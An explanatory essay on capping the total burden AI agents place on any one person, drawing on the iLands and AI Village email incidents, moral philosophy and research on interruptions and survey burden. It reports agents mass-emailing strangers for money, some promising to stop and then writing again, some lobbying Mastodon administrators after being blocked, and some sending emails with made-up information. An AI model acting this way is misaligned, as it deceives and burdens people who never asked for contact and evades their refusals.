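# Limits on the total burden an AI agent places on each person

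## How acceptable acts add up to harm for one person

A per-person limit is a ceiling on the total burden that AI agents may place on any one individual over a stated period. An agent here is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, for example by sending emails, placing calls or filing requests. Burden means the time, money or privacy that such an act takes from a person, or the interruption or worry it causes. The reason for a limit is that small burdens add up. One agent, or several together, can do many things to the same person that are each reasonable but whose total burden is not.

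There is no established standard for per-person limits on AI agents. An operator who wants such a limit in 2026 has to build it from parts developed in fields that faced some version of the problem earlier, including rate limiting in computing, research ethics, debt-collection law, survey sampling, privacy accounting and notification design.

### The iLands emails

In September 2026, AI agents on iLands were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics, looking for strangers who might pay them. iLands is a platform where people create agents with a lasting identity, a memory and, in many cases, an email address. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20, and another asked for a fee to explain what an AI agent is, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026).

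The agents sought money because running them costs money. According to iLands founder Kaixin Tang, in an explanation reposted by the journalist Ernie Smith (2026), about 1,000 of the platform's tokens pay for a dollar of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. An agent whose balance reaches zero enters a recoverable state called "Deep Rest". At the average rate, a starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days, so an agent that earns nothing soon has a reason to look for customers. Tang put the number of agents at more than 27,000. By 16 September the site displayed over 70,000 active agents, according to Antipov's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (2026).

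Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, first noticed the emails on 9 September and had received about 40 within a week. Some came within half an hour of each other. Nearly all opened by mentioning Sebo's research. A few contained only questions, but most were requests for donations or pay for work. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reports that Smith got over a dozen in three days. Koebler's newsroom received three more in the few hours it took to write its article.

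Many of these emails look considerate when read one at a time. *When the Senders Are Machines* describes a pitch that the developer Jonas Kgomo received on 8 September from an agent called Christopher. The agent criticised the positioning of Kgomo's publishing tool in some detail, offered a short memo on the subject, disclosed that it was an AI and added that "no is a complete answer". Another agent, Valdris, identified itself as an iLands agent when it asked the games site Rascal to announce a five-page adventure. Codega (2026) examined Valdris's public log in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*. The log shows that the next day Valdris read a second games site's guidelines, found that the site refused AI-generated work, and did not write to it. When someone at Rascal replied with Rascal's policy against AI, Valdris logged the refusal.

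Other agents behaved worse. Antipov reports second-hand that some promised not to write again unless they got a reply, then repeated the offer. Smith found the tone of the pitches "downright offensive" and argued that the whole approach disregarded CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email. A careful reviewer judging each message alone would have stopped some of them. But better messages might not have helped the recipients. Kgomo can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, whereas a plausible criticism of one's own work takes time to evaluate, and a reader who considers every such message may run out of time.

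Tang apologised to Sebo and wrote, "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but acknowledged that "the burden on recipients is just as real". iLands added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that it could stop either a single email thread or all iLands mail. Tang said three more controls were under review: deduplication across agents, rate limits and a way to make agents stop contacting someone. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of whether iLands had introduced them.

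In October, an iLands agent published one of the last accounts of the case, *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026). The agent confirmed the apology and the link but objected that Smith's article contained several different counts. The counts are more consistent than that suggests, since Smith had posted on 10 September about at least six emails in two days, and the next day's article gave over a dozen in three. A more serious gap is that nobody outside iLands knows how many people the agents wrote to, or how often. Kgomo points out that any claim about scale would need delivery records and a defined period of observation. The known counts come from people who publish under their own names, often about AI, and whom an agent searching the web is likely to find. The counts are therefore good evidence that a few individuals got a great deal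 of this mail, but a poor guide to how much a typical person got.

### What a check on single acts leaves out

An agent's user is the person it works for. The operator is the company or person that deploys the agents and is responsible for them, and a fleet is all of one operator's agents. Sebo was a third party, someone who had not asked for the agents' services but was affected by them.

These roles are harder to assign on iLands. Codega thinks the user behind Valdris, who went by "Maltrix", probably just told the agent to create something and market it. Tang may well be right that no instruction to flood inboxes came from the platform. Probably no user intended it either, since someone who sets up one agent can't see what the others are sending. Only iLands could have seen all the emails to Sebo together, which is the practical reason to treat it as the operator here, regardless of who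 wrote the prompts.

A per-action check tests whether one act is acceptable, without considering earlier acts. For an email to Sebo, it might cover whether the message disclosed that an AI wrote it, whether its claims were true, and whether it was relevant to Sebo's work. The fortieth email could pass on the same grounds as the first, because the problem is that thirty-nine others came before it. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, so whether a message is spam depends partly on how many others are sent. As Kgomo observes, one tailored message does not show how large the campaign behind it is.

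Making the check stricter does little to prevent this. Suppose the check allows any act that places up to *t* points of burden on the recipient. Then the burden on that person from *n* acts can add up to *n* × *t* points, and the check doesn't limit *n*. An operator could lower *t* until even a large *n* did no harm, but the check would then block nearly every useful act.

The two kinds of control serve different purposes, however, and an earlier case shows what a limit on the total would miss. AI Village is a public experiment, built by the non-profit Sage, in which several AI agents with their own computers and internet access pursue open-ended goals. In November 2025 the project reported, in AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, that its Claude agents had attempted to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors or made-up information.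 The goal for Christmas Day was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct what one agent did. It sent thank-you notes about 15 minutes apart to three well-known programmers, first Anders Hejlsberg, then Guido van Rossum, then Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, whose address it had found in the public record of a code change. It then began looking for a fourth person to thank.

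Pike received one email from the agent and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." No sensible ceiling on a running total would have stopped a single email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal". In minutes it surely was, but Pike objected to being thanked by a machine at all. The organisers responded with a rule about the act itself, adding an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited email. They still leave the agents largely alone. AI Digest's *How the AI Village works* describes 20 hours of running time a week with perhaps one to four steering messages. An operator therefore needs rules for single acts as well as a running total, and the remaining difficulty is deciding what to count.

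### Three ways burden builds up

**One agent repeats itself.** This is the familiar case, and software can do it very fast. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* lists six emails a minute among the milder risks of running an agent unsupervised. Antipov relays a case from the iLands episode in which a bot tried 19 times to register an account with a server on the social network Mastodon. Counting each agent's actions is enough to catch this.

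**Many agents each act once.** This may be largely what happened in Sebo's week. If 40 different agents wrote the 40 emails, they were fewer than six in every 10,000 of the agents on the platform, and none was persistent. The agents don't have to coordinate, because they search the same public web with similar aims and tend to find the same people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published two long emails he had received from separate agents in the same month. One ended by saying it had "No ask". Schneier guessed that training data identifies him as someone to write to about security. Agents have also written to Toby Ord, Henry Shevlin and Cameron Berg, researchers whose work touches on the nature or welfare of AI, according to Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*.

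The senders may also have different operators. The founder of the database company DB Pro left one comment in a forum thread of more than a thousand, and two agents found it and wrote to the founder, both disclosing that they were AI. Kgomo identifies one as an iLands agent and the other as representing something called Organ. Months earlier, in *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) had noticed a sharp rise in emails that seemed to come from people telling an AI to find 500 writers and video-makers and send each one a customised promotion. Each of those people may write to Sloan only once. Adding up contacts across unconnected senders is harder than within one fleet, because no sender has the others' records.

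**Different kinds of acts can burden the same person.** Mastodon administrators blocked automated sign-ups from iLands agents, and some of the agents then sent the administrators personal requests to be let in. If sign-up attempts and messages are capped separately, each count might be modest, but the same administrator has to deal with both.

In an invented example, a company runs 50 agents that recruit experts for paid interviews. An email counts as 1 point of burden on the recipient, a follow-up as 2 and a phone call as 5, and no expert may bear more than 10 points in any 30 days. Choosing point values and a limit for real use is a separate problem.

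Suppose one agent in this invented fleet emails an expert, follows up and then phones, for a total of 8 points. A week later a second agent, recruiting for another client, does the same, bringing the expert's total to 16. Separate monthly caps of two emails, two follow-ups and two calls would have allowed all six contacts. Under the 10-point limit, the second agent can send its email, which brings the total to 9. Its follow-up would bring the total to 11, so the agent has to wait until some of the earlier contacts are more than 30 days old.

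Suppose a strict cap on each sender replaced the per-person limit, so that every agent could send one email a week. Few people would call an agent that keeps to this a spammer, but the 50 agents could together send one expert 50 emails in a single week. Even if every email counted as a first contact, that would be 50 points, five times the ceiling. A cap of one email a month, or one a year, would not prevent this, because all 50 agents could still pick the same expert in the same week. With more than 10 agents in the fleet, any sender cap that lets every agent write at all leaves room to break the 10-point ceiling. If the agents had written to 50 different experts instead, each expert would have borne only 1 point. Each agent sends one email in both cases, so no rule that uses only sender counts can forbid the harmful week without also forbidding the harmless one.

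### Protecting a server and protecting a person

Caps on senders are common because most were built to protect servers from overload or budgets from overspending, rather than to limit the burden on each recipient. An ordinary rate limit restricts how many requests or messages one source may send in a given time, and counting by source usually suits those purposes. For example, the bulk-email service Zoho Marketing Automation is introducing a cap of 5,000 emails a day on 14 December 2026 for each sender domain that lacks authentication, as Touil (2026) reports in *Zoho Caps Unauthenticated Sender Domains at 5,000 Emails a Day*. Because the cap counts emails by domain, sending 5,000 emails to one person uses the same allowance as sending one email to each of 5,000 people, and only a different rule could prevent the former.

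iLands had a limit of the budget kind from the start, in its token balances. These restrained what each agent could spend on computing. They did nothing to restrain what the agents cost other people, and they probably made that worse, since an agent with a shrinking balance had more reason to write to strangers. One of Schneier's correspondents was in a similar position: by its own account it had a metered budget, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10.

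A per-person limit counts everything that all the agents in a fleet do to one recipient, across every channel. Requests to a server are often roughly interchangeable, but a phone call interrupts a person more than an email does, so the operator has to weight acts before adding them. An overloaded server may recover within seconds once traffic drops, and a program that is refused can try again a little later. For a person, each new attempt adds to the burden, and the relevant period is more likely to be weeks than seconds.

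A server can also reject a request before doing most of the work, whereas a person generally has to notice a message to refuse it. For example, the iLands unsubscribe link can end all mail from the platform, but only after the recipient has received at least one email and made the effort to use the link. A limit that the operator enforces before sending requires no effort from the recipient.

The controls that Tang lists as under review come fairly close to a per-person limit for email. Rate limits would slow an agent that repeats itself. Deduplication across agents, which Antipov describes as a way to keep several agents from writing to one person at the same time, is meant to prevent what happened to Sebo. Stop-contact controls would keep a person's refusal in force. But unless iLands also counts different kinds of act toward one total, a Mastodon administrator could still get a modest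 number of sign-up attempts on top of a modest number of messages. Controls inside iLands also can't restrict agents that run elsewhere. *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes one such agent, Kudzu, which ran on somebody's laptop and emailed Koebler's newsroom in late August to dispute an article and explain that it had earned nothing.

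## Choosing between a limit on the total and a limit for each person

Sebo received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Suppose each took three minutes to read and dismiss, or two hours in total. If the agents had written to 40 different people instead, the emails would still have taken two hours, but nobody would have spent more than three minutes. Whether that would have been better depends on what a limit is meant to protect, and an operator has to decide this before choosing any numbers.

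An operator could use one of three rules to limit the burdens *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ that an agent places on *n* people. The first is to minimise the total, *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ, for a given amount of useful work. The amount of work has to be fixed because the agent could otherwise minimise the total by contacting nobody. The second is to cap each person's burden at the same limit, *L*. The third is to allow only the burdens that each affected person would accept, so the limit differs from person to person and may be zero.

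| Case | Total burden | Most that one person bears |
|---|---|---|
| 40 three-minute emails to one person | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 40 three-minute emails to 40 people | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| A one-minute message to each of a million people | about 16,700 hours | 1 minute |

A per-person limit of half an hour would forbid the 40 emails to one person and allow everything else in the table. A limit of 100 hours on the total would forbid only the million messages.

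### One person's loss and other people's gain

The best-known argument against judging by the total comes from John Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls argues against utilitarianism, the view that a society is well arranged when it produces the greatest sum of satisfaction. He traces the appeal of this view to the way people accept a loss now for a larger gain later in their own lives. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, as if everyone's losses and gains fell within one life. Rawls therefore objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." For example, Sebo gains an hour by spending two hours sorting email today to save three tomorrow, but loses two hours if agents take that time from Sebo to save their users three.

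Robert Nozick took the same point further, arguing that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own later good, only separate people, some of whom bear burdens for others. He concluded that protections for individuals should constrain what anyone may do, rather than serve as goals to promote. Suppose an operator writes a limit for each expert into its software, and going over one expert's limit would keep two others within theirs. An operator that wants as few breaches as possible would go over that limit, but an operator that treats the limit as a constraint would not.

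Both philosophers were writing about matters far from email. Rawls was concerned with the major institutions of society and warned that the same principles might not suit private associations or everyday customs. Nozick's constraints mainly concerned physical aggression. Their arguments do support the view that an operator needs a better justification for one person's heavy burden than the benefits to everyone else, but they can't show that the right ceiling is 10 points, or even that there should be a fixed ceiling.

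According to a reply collected in *Reading Nozick* (1981), adding across people doesn't require any "silly idea of a social entity". It only requires believing, as most people do, that it is worse for 10 people to suffer a harm than for one person to suffer a similar harm, and better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly. This seems right, but these comparisons are easy because only one thing varies in each, either the number of people or the size of the harm or benefit. The reply doesn't settle the harder question of how to weigh many small burdens against one large one.

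Someone who cares only about the total may still prefer to spread the emails out. Most people can absorb three lost minutes, but they usually have to give something up to find two hours, so two hours may be much more than 40 times as bad as three minutes. An operator can account for this when it measures each person's burden. The total rule would then favour spreading, but it still wouldn't limit the burden on any one person, because a large enough benefit to others could justify it.

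### Small acts that add up within one life

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference to the victim, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but now no torturer makes anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

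Parfit argues that these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as before. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, at least when the person acting knows that enough others will do the same. Nothing has changed for the victims. Each still receives a thousand turns, though the number from any one torturer falls from a thousand to one. A cap on each sender would have missed the harm for the same reason.

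The operator of a fleet of agents has less of an excuse than the Harmless Torturers. They are a thousand people making separate decisions, and each can say that the others caused the pain. An operator with 50 agents is responsible for what all 50 do, so it is more like the torturer who turned one switch a thousand times. The excuse is more tempting when the agents belong to unconnected operators. In a 2018 essay for The New York Times, Bloom and Jordan described a similar problem among people on social media, where a person may hardly notice one ugly comment but several hundred mocking ones could be crushing.

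The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called this an accumulative harm, which Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, explains as a harm that many people's actions cause together, although no single action is enough to cause it. Car exhaust is the standard example. Kernohan argues that theories of rights can't justify protecting people from accumulative harms that affect the public at large, and that regulators should aim to prevent harm to people's interests instead. This suits contact limits too, since Sebo clearly had an interest in keeping the two hours, even if it is hard to say which of 40 emails violated Sebo's rights. People in a city breathe much the same air, so a cap on total emissions protects each of them. But agents choose whom to write to, so a cap on a fleet's total still lets them direct all of it at one person.

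Scanlon's *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) gives a further reason to look beyond single acts. On Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Because people have to live with everything a principle permits, they can object to the combined effect of many agents' acts on one person. An expert may have little reason to object to one relevant email, but more reason to object to a principle that lets any agent send one, because it would permit all 50 agents in the invented fleet to write in the same week.

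People also want justified confidence that others will leave them alone, which Scanlon counts as a separate reason. An operator can offer that confidence by publishing a limit and keeping to it, but not if its agents merely happen to send few emails. Where people need a shared norm but don't have one, Scanlon thinks each party should make some effort to help establish it, rather than just quietly restrain itself. If this is right, an operator that limits its own fleet still has some duty to work with other operators whose agents write to the same people.

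### Adding up claims from different people

Scanlon's earlier work went further and barred adding up different people's claims. In its central example, a technician is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and a rescuer can end them only by interrupting a football match that a vast audience is watching. Most people think the rescuer should interrupt the match, however many viewers there are. Scanlon's explanation was that claims have to be compared one person at a time, and no single viewer's claim is nearly as strong as the technician's. By the same reasoning, small gains to thousands of users could never justify a heavy burden on one expert.

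Scanlon now calls the bar on adding up claims a mistake, because it made it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers rather than one and left out the reasons of most of the people affected. On the revised view, claims can add up if they are relevant to the decision, and a viewer's enjoyment is irrelevant to whether someone should be left in great pain. But Scanlon has no general account of relevance, or of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. The case for a rigid limit is weaker on this view. An eleventh point of burden is far less serious than an electric shock, and if the interviews might help to trace a contaminated medicine, the benefits to others are surely relevant.

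Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, is more sceptical, concluding that many of the principles contractualists propose seem to be aggregation under another name. A numerical cap involves something similar, since an operator that chooses 10 points rather than 5 has presumably weighed the experts' time against what the extra contacts achieve. But the timing matters, because with a fixed cap the operator does this weighing once, in advance, and an agent trying to fill an interview can't redo it before every email.

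*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the harm to one person as how far their wellbeing falls below a default level, or below the level an alternative act would have given them, whichever is lower. The three researchers doubt that adding up these harms is an adequate way to measure the harm to a group. Adding them up assumes that a harm of 1 to one person is equivalent to a harm of 1 to another. It also ignores who is harmed. If a policy harms 1,000 people out of 100,000, it matters whether they are a random selection or all belong to one disadvantaged group. And the sum of expected harms is the same whether a policy is certain to harm one particular person or gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, although people tend to find the first policy more troubling.

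Beckers and colleagues propose keeping the sum but adding a penalty, α, if the average harm in some group exceeds the average in the whole population by an amount β. The modeller lists the groups in advance, and a group can be a single person. Suppose there are 40 people, each email takes 3 minutes, and each lost minute counts as one unit of harm. If one person gets all 40 emails, that person's harm is 120 and the population average is 3. If β is 30, the penalty applies and the score is 120 + α. If each person gets one email, nobody is above the average and the score is 120.

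This captures unfairness, but it doesn't replace a per-person limit. If all 40 people got 40 emails each, everyone would lose two hours, nobody would be above average, and there would be no penalty. The sum would rise to 80 hours, but the formula has no threshold that makes two hours too much for one person. The two approaches also differ when every available plan overburdens somebody. The penalty then applies to every plan, and the choice again depends on comparing sums. A per-person limit would rule out all the plans, so the operator would have to contact fewer people or wait.

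### When a cap raises the total

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have a good objection to this strictness. Suppose an expert in the invented example has already borne 6 points, and one phone call would settle an interview. The call would bring the expert to 11 points, which is over the cap, so the agent starts again with someone new and sends an email, follows up and calls. The cap has replaced 5 points of burden with 8. The real difference is larger if the first expert is retired and enjoys the calls, while the second is a surgeon with a full schedule of operations.

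A partial answer is that the agent didn't have to find a replacement. If it had waited for the first expert's points to expire, or if the company had managed with one interview fewer, the cap would have lowered the total. The objection is stronger when the agent has to contact somebody, for example to find out which hospitals still hold a faulty device. Better point values and better ways of spreading contacts would reduce the problem, but probably not remove it. A uniform limit will sometimes move a burden to someone less able to bear it, and an operator that adopts one has to accept this to protect each person.

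The acceptance rule avoids some of that drawback, because the retired expert could agree to more calls and the surgeon to none. It is also the only one of the three rules that would clearly have stopped the thank-you email to Rob Pike, which added very little to any total but was plainly unwelcome. But it is hard to find out what people would accept. Asking is itself a contact, and if 50 agents each ask an expert for permission, the expert gets 50 emails. A person might also agree to each of several calls and still regret the total. An operator that asks should therefore ask once for the whole fleet, and ask about the total.

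Before a first contact, the operator has to judge what a person would have good reason to accept. For a related problem, the philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but most also benefit from being able to drive. Paid interviews might pass a similar test if the experts who get the emails also have a fair chance of getting the fees. The iLands emails that asked Sebo for donations would probably fail it.

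### One minute from each of a million people

If a fleet takes one minute from each of a million people, it uses about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work, without bringing anyone near a per-person limit. Under the 10-point ceiling, a million first emails would put 1 point on each recipient, and the fleet could still add nine more points to each. A per-person limit of *L* points allows a total of *N* × *L* across *N* people, and it doesn't restrict *N*.

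Under some of the theories above, there is little wrong with this. If the default in the formula from Beckers and colleagues already allows for five minutes of nuisance a week, a lost minute isn't a harm, and neither are a million of them spread across a million people. On Scanlon's revised view, small claims from different people can count among the downsides of rejecting a principle, but they can't combine into a reason to reject one, because no single person has them all. Each recipient could object only to their own lost minute, which is a weak objection unless the same principle lets many other senders take a minute from them too.

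Parfit considers it a serious mistake to ignore trivial effects on very large numbers of people. In one of the book's examples, a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand others by two seconds each, a total of more than half an hour. When most people drive, everyone loses a lot of time every day. One could object to the total loss each driver causes, or to what the drivers do together. Only the first objection would apply to a single operator that sent a million messages once, if nobody else did anything similar. Parfit was inclined to think that a lone torturer would act wrongly even if nobody could notice the effects, but he knew many people who disagreed. It is easier to argue against sending the million messages, because people can notice losing a minute.

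Philosophers responding to Parfit have debated whether causing a tiny harm to each of a great many people could be as wrong as causing a substantial harm to one. The chapter *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* asks what counts as proportionate defence against someone who would inflict only tiny harms, but on a large number of victims. It suggests that such a person seems, in some cases, liable to be killed in defence of the victims. Killing that person would be very hard to justify if tiny harms never added up across people.

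A harm that is unlikely for any one person also becomes likely to happen to someone when an agent contacts many people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argued that probabilistic risk assessment deals with tiny effects on many people better than Parfit's framework does. If one recipient in 100,000 loses money by acting on an error in an agent's message, a mailing to a million people will cause about ten such losses. Recording the burden as one minute per recipient would leave out these losses.

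A warning about a contaminated medicine could easily be worth a million lost minutes. But if the invented company emailed a million people to fill 100 interviews, each interview would take up about 167 hours of strangers' time, and it is hard to imagine an interview that would justify this.

### Which fleets need both limits

When a fleet can reach only a small group, a per-person limit also keeps the total fairly low. If there were 300 suitable experts in the invented example, the 10-point ceiling would allow at most 3,000 points in any 30 days, and a separate limit on the total might add little. A fleet needs both limits if it can write to anyone with a public address or if its messages carry a small risk of serious harm. When a burden falls on the public at large, as when machine-written pages clutter search results, the operator may be unable to assign it to individuals and so has to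 rely on a limit on the total.

Where both limits apply, the arguments above favour ruling out any plan that exceeds the per-person limit, then choosing the remaining plan with the lowest total. If that total is still too high for what the contacts would achieve, the operator should scale the project back. A person's refusal should override both limits, however few points that person has borne.

iLands is a case that needs both. A per-person limit would have spared Sebo most of the 40 emails. But if each of the platform's 27,000 agents wrote to one new stranger a day, they would send about 810,000 emails in 30 days, and no recipient need get more than one.

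## Deciding what counts as a burden and how much

An operator can't apply either limit until it can say how much an email burdens its recipient compared with a phone call. Its scale has to cover the time a message takes up, the interruption, expense and worry it causes, and the burdens an agent can place on people it never contacts. For example, an agent can damage an expert's reputation by telling a client something false about them, or it can pass on the expert's home address.

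### Counts, minutes, points and asking people

Counting the demands on a person is a crude way to measure burden, but it works better than one might expect. *Strain, loss of time, or even gain?*, a systematic review of studies of people working outside their normal hours, found that doing so more often was linked to more strain, more exhaustion and worse sleep, while the amount of time spent on it mostly had no significant link with any of these. In an experiment reported in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, researchers randomly assigned people with pain syndromes to get 3, 6 or 12 questionnaires a day for two weeks. Those who got more reported a greater burden afterwards.

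The number of messages is a poor measure of burden when agents can change how much each one contains. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models as customer-service agents and limited how many messages each could send asking the customer optional questions. The share of those messages that contained more than one question rose from 52.5% with no limit to 64.1% with a limit of one per conversation. An operator that counts emails gives its agents a similar reason to put several requests in one email.

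Counting minutes would account for the longer email but miss much of the burden of interruptions. *Attention hijacked* reports that each smartphone-style notification slowed people doing a concentration test for about seven seconds. At that rate, the interruptions from 40 emails would have taken less than five minutes of Sebo's time, compared with two hours of reading.

But interruptions do more than take time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people, mostly German students, answer emails in the role of a human resources manager. In some rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them by phone or instant message about every two minutes. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes in those rounds, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions. Judging by that time alone, the interruptions helped. People made no more errors when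 interrupted, though they wrote slightly less. Yet their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

An alternative is to ask people how burdened they feel. Survey researchers have studied burden for decades because long questionnaires put people off. Yan and Williams, in *Response Burden*, found four approaches in that literature: asking people directly, measuring the task (its length, for example), asking about attitudes such as interest in the topic, and looking for consequences such as unwillingness to take part again. Only the direct question measures the feeling, and the approaches can give different results. In a four-week study of people using an app, the number of uses and the time spent were not closely related to how difficult people found the task or whether they thought their time was well spent.

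The answers get worse with repetition, though. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes interviews with people who had answered repeated questionnaires for many months. They coped by answering quickly, and their answers became more neutral over time. An operator would do better to ask a small sample once and use the answers to set weights for everyone. Even then, the most overburdened people may be the least likely to reply.

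Weighted points give each act a value that an agent can look up before acting. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that gave each question 1 point, up to 1 more if it was hard to read, and up to 1 more if it was avoidable, for example because the customer had already answered it. They fixed these weights before collecting any human judgements. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they judged the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their judgements almost as well, at 73.6%, while the word count of the questions was little better than chance, at 56.7%.

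This suggests that an operator should assign points to needless messages before it addresses long ones. The evidence is thin, since the annotators read conversations with simulated customers and didn't have to answer any messages themselves. Still, points are the most practical basis for a limit, because they put calls and emails on one scale and don't require a new survey before each contact.

### Worse off than what?

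Giving an act points assumes that it leaves the person worse off, which requires a comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. Suppose the agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. With d as the default action and U as the affected person's utility, the harm is

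h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y′, given what actually happened, and the sum runs over every possible y′. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, averaged over the ways the default might have turned out. Cases where they would have been worse off count as zero. The formula for the benefit is the same, but with the two utilities swapped.

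An email from the invented fleet can be compared with a default of "no email", with utility measured in minutes of the expert's time. Reading the email takes 3 minutes. Nine times out of ten, the expert dismisses it, so the harm is 3 minutes and the benefit is zero. One time in ten, the expert accepts an interview worth an hour of free time to them, so the benefit is 57 minutes and the harm is zero. The expected harm is therefore 2.7 minutes and the expected benefit is 5.7 minutes. The expected benefit minus the expected harm is 3 minutes, which is the email's overall effect on the expert's expected utility. Richens and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general.

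An agent that cared only about the expert's expected utility would send the email. Richens and colleagues suggest multiplying harm by 1 + λ, where λ is how averse the agent should be to causing harm. In this example, the agent would not send the email if λ were above about 1.1. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) instead keeps the average harm below a chosen level, but the average can stay low even if one person gets 40 emails.

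The result depends heavily on the default, which Richens and colleagues leave to whoever applies the formula. In one of their examples, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She hasn't harmed him if the clubs would have been a gift, but she has if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. Similarly, an agent doesn't burden an expert by not offering a paid interview, but it does if it withholds the fee after the interview.

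The default level of wellbeing that Beckers and colleagues use, including in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), could be a poor fit for contact limits. If the operator based the default on a normal inbox, then the more spam people usually got, the less any new email would count as a burden.

A fleet creates a further problem, because if one agent hadn't emailed the expert, another might well have. The first agent's email then did no harm compared with a world in which only that agent holds back, and the same excuse could apply to each of the 50 agents. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have. They calculate the direct harm by holding Eve's behaviour fixed, so Alice can't use Eve as an excuse. The operator can do the equivalent by making the default "no agent in the fleet contacts this person".

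### Failed attempts, requests and benefits

CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, a US rule on debt collection, counts unanswered phone calls towards its frequency limits. According to the trade association ACA International, it doesn't count calls that fail to connect, for example because of a busy signal or an out-of-service number. This distinction seems right for agents too, because a ringing phone can interrupt someone who doesn't pick up, while a bounced email reaches nobody. The invented fleet should count an unanswered call as the full 5 points, since a lower count would encourage agents to keep trying.

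If a collector learns that it has been calling a wrong number, the earlier calls don't count as calls to the person it was looking for. That is fair to the collector, but someone else received those calls, so a fleet should move the points to that person.

Contact that someone has asked for shouldn't count, within limits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) excludes calls made with the person's prior consent, but the consent lasts at most seven days and ends sooner if a conversation about the debt takes place. For the fleet, a call that an expert requests shouldn't count toward the expert's burden, but the request shouldn't exempt later calls.

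Messages that an agent has to send are different, because the recipient didn't ask for them. When Zhang and colleagues exempted exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks, a limit of one question cut the burden on customers by 73%. The reduction was only 37.7% when they also counted each required exchange as 1 unit. A privacy notice takes time to read even if the law requires it, so the fleet should count it.

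The operator shouldn't subtract benefits from burdens in a person's burden record. If it did, a $300 interview fee could cancel out dozens of follow-ups. The agent would also have to estimate the benefit in advance, while working for a user who wants the contact to go ahead. The CFPB treats a benefit as a possible excuse for a particular call, such as one warning that a late fee is due the next day, but doesn't let it offset other calls. An operator can likewise consider benefits when deciding whether a contact is worthwhile, then record the contact's full burden.

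Some people are more easily harmed than others, but it is hard to guess who. Mark and colleagues expected people with a strong need for structure to cope worse with interruptions, but found that they finished faster. Their two personality measures together explained only about 14% of the variation in finishing times. Collecting personality data about strangers would also invade their privacy. The operator should let people say what they find difficult. A surgeon, for example, could ask for phone calls to count double. The operator can also raise the points for a whole group where the risk is plain, such as recently bereaved people.

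### Why 40 emails can cost more than 40 times one

So far, each act has counted for a fixed number of points, but the tenth email a person gets in a week may be more of a burden than the first. Suppose the *n*th email counts for 1 + 0.1(*n* − 1) points. The first counts for 1 point, the second for 1.1 and the fortieth for 4.9. Forty emails to one person add up to 40 + 0.1 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 118 points. If they went to 40 different people, the total would be 40.

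Research on interruptions at work gives some reason to expect a pattern like this. In *Just more of the same, or different?*, Baethge, Rigotti and Roe propose that strain accelerates as interruptions accumulate, because interruptions lead to time pressure and mistakes, correcting the mistakes takes more time, and the person has less chance to recover. They cite an experiment that interrupted people up to 12 times during a complex computer game. People took longer to resume playing in the second and third 20-minute blocks than in the first.

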